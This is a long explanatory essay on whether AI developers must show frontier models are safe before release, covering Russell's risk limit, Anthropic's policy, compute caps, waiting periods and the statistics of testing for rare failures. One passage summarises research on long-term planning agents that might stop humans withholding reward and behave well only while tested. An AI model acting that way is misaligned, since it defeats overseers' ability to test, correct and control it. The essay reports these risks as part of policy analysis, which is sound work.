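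Russell's explanation concerns how engineers make these systems. For most of AI's history, they divided a problem into parts, understood each part and put the parts together, much as they would to design an aircraft. Developers now start with a network of up to a trillion adjustable numbers and make an enormous number of small changes to them until the output is good. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers do. Russell told the Senate that language models learn by imitating people and probably pick up humanlike objectives in the process, but that developers can't determine what those objectives are or when the models might act on them.

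The title of a London Futurists podcast episode, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, sums up Russell's alternative. He wants machines whose only purpose is to further human interests and which start out uncertain what those interests are. They would learn by observing people's choices, and ask or hold back when unsure. For example, a machine that didn't know what colour people wanted the sky to be would leave the sky alone. Russell expects the uncertainty to be permanent because he thinks perfect agreement between a machine's goals and people's wishes is unattainable, as InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports. He says researchers can already solve a mathematical version of this problem under idealised conditions.

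He would enforce the change through hardware, with chips that check a proof that software is safe before running it. This would prevent people from copying an unsafe model and running it elsewhere. The approach depends on developers having such proofs, which current methods don't provide.

Russell's second stage assumes that systems are hard to certify mainly because their training is opaque. If the main reason is instead that general-purpose systems can do so many different things, or that the disasters in question are rare, a system built on his principles could be just as hard to certify. Its developer would still have to show that the system matched the idealised mathematics when running on physical computers and interacting with people.

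Russell also assumes that methods for understanding AI will improve more slowly than AI becomes harder to understand. But more capable systems might help with that work, for instance by writing proofs or finding flaws in other models. He also treats the failure to show that present systems are safe as evidence that developers will fail with future systems, though the reasons for failing could differ. A developer might be unable to rule out help with biological weapons today, but still have good evidence that its model is too limited to escape human control. Developers could then show that the risk of losing control is acceptable now but not later, which would support Russell's conclusion for a different reason.

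This stage is in some tension with Russell's insistence on the podcast that "we're not banning anything". If current methods can never meet the requirement, then it is a ban on those methods. Russell could answer that it isn't a ban on AI, and that a regulator has no obligation to set a standard that an industry can meet with the technology it has chosen.

### Broader and narrower versions

Other critics of the companies agree that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, but they apply this requirement to different systems and at different times.

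*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) named one version of this objection. It proposes that anyone developing or deploying high-risk AI should present a positive case that the activity keeps risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Technical evidence could cover how a model behaves, what happens inside it and how its developer trained it. The case would also cover the company, including its security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. The proposal is broader than a rule about deployment because it also applies to training. It is more flexible than a demand for mathematical proof because a regulator could weigh different kinds of evidence together.

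*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also endorses an affirmative safety approach, and applies it to a longer list of harms, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It recommends limits that are "good, not perfect", with safety margins to allow for errors in the estimates. A margin helps when the plausible estimates are fairly close together. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, as in the earlier example of a biological attack, a regulator who requires even the highest one to fall below the limit will reject almost every system.

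Russell also co-authored a narrower and much stricter proposal, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). It concerns agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people can. If such an agent is trained to maximise a reward that humans control, it has an incentive to stop them from ever withholding the reward. Testers can't learn whether it would do this without giving it a real chance, and then they may not be able to stop it. A capable agent might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

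Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, and that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Affirmative safety would in principle let a developer proceed after presenting enough evidence, but under this proposal a good test result would not lift the ban. The proposal would leave most AI unrestricted, including any system that is neither a long-term planner nor capable enough to get around its overseers.

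The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, covers an even narrower range of systems. Superintelligence means AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, including Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing it until the public wants it and, in the words of The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), "science paves a safe way forward". More than 800 people had signed by the time of Russell's interviews that December.

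The statement's test for safety is broad agreement among scientists rather than a probability, which leaves open who counts as a scientist and how many dissenters would be too many. Its requirement of public support goes further than Russell's numbered argument. A company that had shown its risk to be below one in 100 million could deploy under his rule without asking anyone, but under the statement it would still need the public's backing.

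The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. About 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would wait for proof and people who would refuse even then, and the result gives little indication of how strong a proof they want. "Proven safe" sounds attractive when the question leaves out the drawbacks of waiting, and someone who picked that answer might be content with ordinary product testing. Still, the poll makes it difficult to claim that the public has silently consented to the race to build superhuman AI.

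### Whether precaution also forbids a block

The best-known objection to this kind of reasoning is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle requires regulators to act against a possible serious harm even without proof that it will occur. Sunstein argued that every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible serious harm. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market may prevent side effects but let patients die of the disease. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it, so it gives no guidance.

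Withholding an AI model might delay a vaccine or give the lead to a developer who cares less about safety. If a possible catastrophe is enough reason to forbid deployment, it should also be enough to forbid blocking deployment when the block could lead to a catastrophe.

Defenders of precaution have replied by narrowing the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) would apply it when nobody has reliable probabilities, some options could end in disaster, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what they can secure by being careful. The companies' own account of measurement indicates that reliable probabilities are missing. But a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about the gains, so Gardiner's conditions fit AI only if the potential loss is so large that even a cure for that disease looks small beside it. Extinction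 might be a large enough loss, but a cyberattack that closed some hospitals for a week would not be.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a version of the principle must be consistent, meaning that the standard used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If the standard is a credible path to human extinction, critics of a block would have to describe such a path from leaving models unreleased. Asteroids are too unlikely to qualify. Russell estimates the risk at one in 500 million per year, so a ten-year delay would expose humanity to a chance of about one in 50 million. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are better candidates if AI would make them less likely, though it could also make them more likely.

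Sunstein, too, accepts a form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The objection remains fair only as a criticism of Russell's limit, which covers deaths from deploying AI but not deaths from withholding it. Russell's appeal to consent offers a partial defence. Many people think it is worse for a company to impose a risk on people by releasing a dangerous system than to fail to provide a benefit by withholding a useful one. But anyone who counts both kinds of death equally will not accept the first step of his argument as it stands.

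### Where the block would start

Another complaint is that Russell's demand would ban harmless systems. Nobody has calculated that a translation program has less than a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, or thinks its developer should have to. If deployment required such a calculation, most software would be illegal.

Russell's argument avoids this because it applies only to grave risks. Somebody then has to decide which systems pose such risks before anyone has measured them. The usual answer is a capability threshold. Developers could freely release models below it, but would have to show that the risk was acceptable for any model above it. A program that can only translate would be well below the threshold, while a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or carry out AI research with little supervision, would be well above it.

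Not all of Russell's proposals fit this answer. His Senate statement listed defamation as a red line, and it also described language models inventing damaging claims about real people. A developer who had to prove that its chatbot would never do this could not release any chatbot, even a weak one. Russell's more recent position is easier to defend. He said in the webinar that different harms call for different tolerances, and that a system impersonating a human once a month might be acceptable. Small harms could then have limits loose enough to check with ordinary testing, and the limit of one in 100 million could be reserved for extinction.

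Even with a capability threshold, some models will still fall in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", neither clearly below the threshold nor clearly above it. Russell's reasoning supports applying the full demand to these models, because a mistake would then delay a product rather than cause a catastrophe.

Regulators can reduce the number of doubtful cases by first screening models by the computing power used to train them. The Berkeley report notes that this has become the common first test of which models need closer scrutiny, and that the EU's AI Act relies on it. Developers know the figure, and the test exempts the great majority of software. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, because better methods let developers get more ability from the same amount, so the cut-off would have to fall over time. A model above the cut-off would then face capability tests, and would have to meet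 Russell's limit only if it failed them or the results were unclear.

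## The view that safety cannot be shown but deployment should not be blocked for that reason

Some people accept that nobody can show a frontier model is safe, but don't think this is a reason to block its deployment. Some worry about competition, because a careless developer may take the place of a careful one that stops. Others want to slow AI development soon, but expect a rule based on safety cases to take effect too late or to let dangerous models through. They prefer limits that a developer can meet without proving safety.

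### The argument from competition

Anthropic bases its current policy on the first worry. It says that earlier versions committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. The third version drops that commitment because of what the company calls a collective action problem. The overall risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

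Suppose a careful company and a careless one are racing to build very powerful AI, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If the careful company drops out, the careless one finishes alone and the chance rises to 12%. The careful company can't show that the risk is acceptable, because 10% is too high, but the world is still safer if it continues than if it drops out. If both companies stopped, the chance might fall to 1%, so the argument for continuing depends on the careless company refusing to stop.

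Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly argued in January 2025 that a more responsible company should often continue without a high-assurance safety case, meaning one that outsiders can audit and that supports a very low probability of catastrophe. He doubted that companies could produce such a case for powerful systems, even on optimistic assumptions, so a company that insisted on one would probably have to stop competing to build them.

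Anthropic's policy puts some conditions on using this argument. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk of its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must also cover:

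- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how much that comparison affected its decision
- what good it expects from keeping or improving its models
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. All of these approvers still work for or oversee the company they are judging, and the policy doesn't specify how high the absolute risk would have to be for them to refuse.

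An appendix contains commitments that depend on competitors. The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. For models of any capability, if a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort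 to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation the policy was written to prepare for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. The promise to delay takes effect only on clear evidence about competitors, so the burden of proof falls on those who argue for stopping. Doubt about competitors would leave the company free to continue, whereas it adopted stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether its models could help make biological weapons.

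### When every company makes the same argument

Every developer can believe that it is more careful than the others. If five companies each believe this, all five will continue, and each can describe its own contribution to the risk as small. Extra analysis and board approval might expose a company that makes this argument dishonestly, but all five could be sincere.

The argument from competition is also a weaker objection to Russell than it may look, because a company's reason not to stop alone is not a reason to oppose a law that stops every company. Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. Its policy says the best way to get strong safety arguments from every frontier developer is probably to have third parties decide which arguments are adequate. This is close to what Russell wants, but without his numerical limit on risk.

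The competitive argument can also be made about careless developers in countries where the law doesn't apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes this passage and disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could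 without losing the race.

Lifland thus accepts the argument from competition as a last resort. He and Amodei disagree about whether to seek an agreement before relying on that argument, and about how soon researchers could learn to build superintelligence safely.

### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Critics say that Anthropic broke a promise when it adopted the new policy. They had understood the old one as a commitment to pause on its own if the danger grew too great, and some say that employees described it to them that way. Defenders reply that Anthropic always intended to revise the policy, and that the policy was meant to work mainly by prompting regulation, which hardly any government was willing to pass.

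The old text gives each side some support. The policy's change log entry for October 2024 refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a footnote in that version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The defenders are also right that Anthropic never gave up the power to change the text. The commitment was real while it lasted, but Anthropic dropped it before having to carry out a long and expensive pause. Other developers can expect any voluntary promise, including the commitments in the new appendix, to be dropped in the same way, so a company that wanted its rivals to rely on its word would need something harder to revise, such as a law or a contract.

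Anthropic has since slowed down slightly on its own. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

### Whether to stop first

In autumn 2026, the writer Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay about people who want AI companies to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined SURA as the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect others to continue, and that their employees should quit, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes this definition and summarises the essay's argument.

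Alexander would prefer that all governments and companies agree to a pause. He thinks this probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures that turn out well, careful companies will have built powerful AI first and made it safe. Persuading those companies to stop, or their best employees to leave, would spoil that fallback. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Alexander's best point is the importance of this fallback. He replies that employees who resign in protest can help bring about a global pause, and that moderate versions of the strategy may help even without one.

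In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving describes a company that stops training frontier models and perhaps also stops running smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. It keeps its staff and moves them to safety research and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and can adapt the definition later as others join.

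Under Irving's plan, a company pauses first and then finds out what its rivals will do. Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if their rivals do, because a company that had made this promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies don't usually do. Anthropic's commitments have this weakness, since they require the company to be sure about its competitors before it pauses.

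The company loses some of its lead, but the loss is limited because the company can resume. Somebody would still have to judge whether the others had really paused and how long to give them. A company under commercial pressure might decide quickly that the experiment had failed.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, as he describes it, careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. He argues that this is in practice the same as the plan of people who simply want America to win, because both groups think they are the good side and should therefore accelerate. Buterin would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he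 thinks Alexander's fallback fails this test.

Alexander answered with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. One is that war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender. Another is that nuclear weapons are terrible, but a country shouldn't destroy its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace suggests a different comparison, in which your company works on AI safety while another builds a doomsday device. Your company then decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether you should stay.

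These analogies differ in what makes the situation dangerous. A doomsday device is dangerous whoever owns it, but a Ukrainian victory wouldn't destroy Ukraine, so it matters who wins the war. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company would probably succeed in making superintelligence safe, and Pace's fit if it would probably fail. Developers can't yet show how likely they are to succeed, so the argument from competition depends on the kind of unproven safety claim it was meant to make unnecessary. The argument does require less evidence than Russell's rule, since the careful company only has to be safer than its rivals. A company with a 50% chance of causing disaster would meet that test if its rivals' chance were 60%.

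### What waiting would cost

The other common reason for continuing is the good that AI could do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it from a worse position. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes much further, arguing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies" and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

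The pseudonymous author worries that a pause could become permanent. Progress in AI depends on steadily improving chips and on rapidly growing investment, which relies on momentum. Investors are easily frightened, and if they withdrew during a pause, progress would depend on the slow improvement in chips alone and restarting would be difficult. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this kind of fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. In her view, people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

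The medical benefits let us put rough numbers on this disagreement. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a block delays this by one year. Six million more people would die because of the delay. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than are lost if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Anyone who thinks that extinction is a serious possibility, and that a year of safety work would noticeably reduce the risk, should accept the delay.

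For smaller disasters, a delay must reduce the risk by much more to be justified. If the delay would lead to six million deaths and the attack would kill ten million people, the delay would have to lower the chance of the attack by 60 percentage points. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a strong objection to a long, general block meant to prevent attacks of that size, but a much weaker objection to one meant to prevent extinction. In both cases, someone has to judge how much the delay would reduce the risk, and a year of delay would lead to just as many deaths if nobody did any useful safety work during it.

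### The case against waiting for safety cases

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, separates two abilities that a society needs to develop AI safely. "Risk evaluation" is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous AI development is, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold it back when necessary. Russell's rule makes restraint depend on evaluation. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluation isn't good enough to rely on in this way and wants restraint anyway.

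The group makes its case in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In the version Westover criticises, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

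Westover first imagines a magic box that always correctly indicates whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. He thinks relying on the box alone would still be a mistake. A company could follow the box's result and keep a dangerous model on its servers without deploying it, but spies could still steal the model or the methods used to make it. The box also wouldn't show how long it takes to stop. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expected.

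He adds that others will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now gains credibility by giving something up. If auditors blocked models that behaved badly in use or in tests, companies would have a reason to keep models private and to avoid tests that reveal what the models can do, such as tests of hacking ability. The public would then know less about what AI could do.

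According to Westover, nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated documents while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, which would let companies carry on as before, but with official approval. Regulators could also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

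Westover's prediction assumes that auditors will apply a low standard of proof. Russell would have them reject any case that isn't compelling, which on Westover's account would mean rejecting every dangerous model. Westover also mentions, as a smaller concern, that the rule might stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead. He can hold both worries because nobody has settled the standard of proof.

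In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described a risk-based regime as ideal if a government ran it well. The regime would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even very inefficient ones, and let them advance when they had a strong safety case. The group preferred other rules because risk assessment is subjective, which makes such a regime vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. But it does not oppose giving governments the power to block a model. Lifland supports that power, despite expecting bitter disputes over its use, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

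### Caps on computing power

The AI Futures Project's main alternative is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Under a cap, the company would keep its chips but move most of them to serving customers and safety work. Capability research would fall to 19%, while serving customers would rise to 51% and other research to 11%.

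The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and which model it involved. It would then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to capability research, using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

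A developer could comply without showing that any model was safe. Someone would still have to decide what counts as capability research, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define it precisely. They would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably would probably count, though it is also safety work. But an auditor can examine a job run on a chip to judge what it was for, which is easier than judging how likely a model is to cause an unprecedented disaster.

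A cap also assumes that the benefits of slowing capability research outweigh the drawbacks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from capability research with taking it from customers. In Gan's economic model, more safety research lowers the danger from each later advance. Taking the computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source is better depends on how much customers gain once the period of rapid progress is over.

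Under Gan's main assumptions, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. If this is right, a company could get most of the available safety without slowing capabilities. But Gan assumed the starting probabilities and how much safety research helps, and developers can't measure either. The remaining chance of catastrophe would also be at least 14%, which is higher than any proposed risk threshold.

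### Waiting periods

Another way to slow progress is to make companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one, since each model speeds up work on its successor. In his proposals for legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Westover would prefer six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

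Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies comply with those periods throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
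| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues during it, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect. All of these numbers are very uncertain because they come from a model of how AI will speed up AI research, which nobody has been able to check against experience. The comparison between measures is therefore more useful than the exact figures.

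For the longer waiting period, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and somebody would have to judge which models qualify. A company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small upgrades internally. An agency with the power to extend the period would still have to assess risk to decide when to do so.

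Enforcing this kind of restriction requires the same records as enforcing a cap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could evade almost any such restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor who can't account for all of a company's computing power can't tell whether the company is using a new model for research too early.

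Neither measure would bind Chinese companies if only America adopted it. Westover thinks America can slow down because it is several months ahead, and because Chinese developers progress largely by following American work and so would slow down too. If attempts at an international ban failed, he would want America to sabotage China's AI development to gain time. Sabotage would carry its own dangers, which would have to be weighed against the danger of going faster.

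### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a capability threshold. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

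The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Lower numbers generally indicate a better model. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a tester can calculate with little effort, without assessing how a terrorist might use the model.

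Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at writing software or planning without making it better at predicting text.

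Even a perfect measure would only show when a developer had reached a limit. Somebody would still have to decide where to set the limits and whether the developer's safeguards were adequate for passing the next one. Judging the safeguards requires something very like a safety case, so OpenAI's proposal would only postpone the problem of showing safety until each limit was reached.

### Producing the evidence first

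Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, argued in September 2026 that somebody has to produce evidence before anyone can verify claims about safety. Even an auditor with full legal powers can't check a compute cap if the company never logged its jobs, or assess a safety case if nobody ran the experiments it would need to cite.

Whether a government eventually chooses Russell's rule or one of the alternatives, companies could start logging their use of computing power now, since the same records would serve for a cap or a waiting period of any length. Evidence about the models themselves is harder to prepare in advance, because somebody has to decide which experiments would be convincing, and the results may no longer apply by the time the next model is ready.

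## How much testing can prove about rare disasters

The simplest evidence that a system is safe is a long run of tests without a failure. Statisticians can calculate how much such a run proves, and it proves almost nothing about the risk of very rare disasters.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass 100 trials in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. It would pass 300 in a row only 4.9% of the time, so 300 passes are fairly good evidence.

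Statisticians often ask for 95% confidence, which means rejecting any failure rate p that would have produced n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below a limit L, the tester needs about 3/L trials without a failure.

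| Limit | What counts as a trial | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 per request | One request to a chatbot | 3,000 requests |
| One in a million per reactor per year | One nuclear reactor running for a year | 3 million reactor-years |
| One in 100 million per year (Russell's limit for AI) | One year in which the world uses the AI | 300 million years |

A computer could run the first test in an afternoon. The roughly 400 reactors now operating would need about 7,500 years to complete the second. The third would take 300 million years, and we can't shorten it by running copies side by side because there is only one world.

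Dividing the year into smaller trials doesn't help by itself. If people send AI systems a trillion requests a year, Russell's limit becomes one catastrophe per 10^20 requests. Testers would need 3 × 10^20 requests, which is again 300 million years' worth of use.

The amount of testing needed depends much more on how strict the limit is than on the standard of proof. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the testing by only about 2.3, while making the limit 1,000 times stricter multiplies it by 1,000. A single failure raises the number of trials needed at 95% confidence from three divided by the limit to about 4.7 divided by it.

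### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to check software against limits of this kind. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

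Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear, because testing finds the most common bugs first.

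The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and several teams get them wrong. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards to get a tiny number is also assuming that the failures are independent.

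Systems that do very little are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, they can simulate enough use in 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also found that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Frontier models are at the other extreme, because customers use them constantly and for almost everything.

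*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) contains the best-known result from this period, which gives the chance that a program will keep running, given only that it has not failed so far. Suppose the program fails at a constant rate, and an observer initially considers every rate equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. For a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

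This method gives the same result as the rule of three, which is that the same observer should be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t. An observer with other reasons for trusting the program can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence must then come from those reasons rather than from the test. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who can test a program for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, must more or less believe this before the test begins.

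A developer's good record gives some reason for trust, but not much. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the eleventh product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh product is much like the first ten, whereas AI companies release new models because they differ from the old ones.

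### Miles on the road

Self-driving cars show what testing can achieve when failures are less rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

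This is the most favourable case, in which nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, and a few million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

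Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer, though the figure doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

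Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so it did not have the evidence when it first had to decide whether to carry them. The company writes that it decides whether a version is safe enough by making a safety case before release, then checks that judgement against the crash record. A society can reasonably learn about cars in this way, because each bad crash harms a few people and the company can then withdraw the cars or repair the software.

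### Why the arithmetic is too kind to AI

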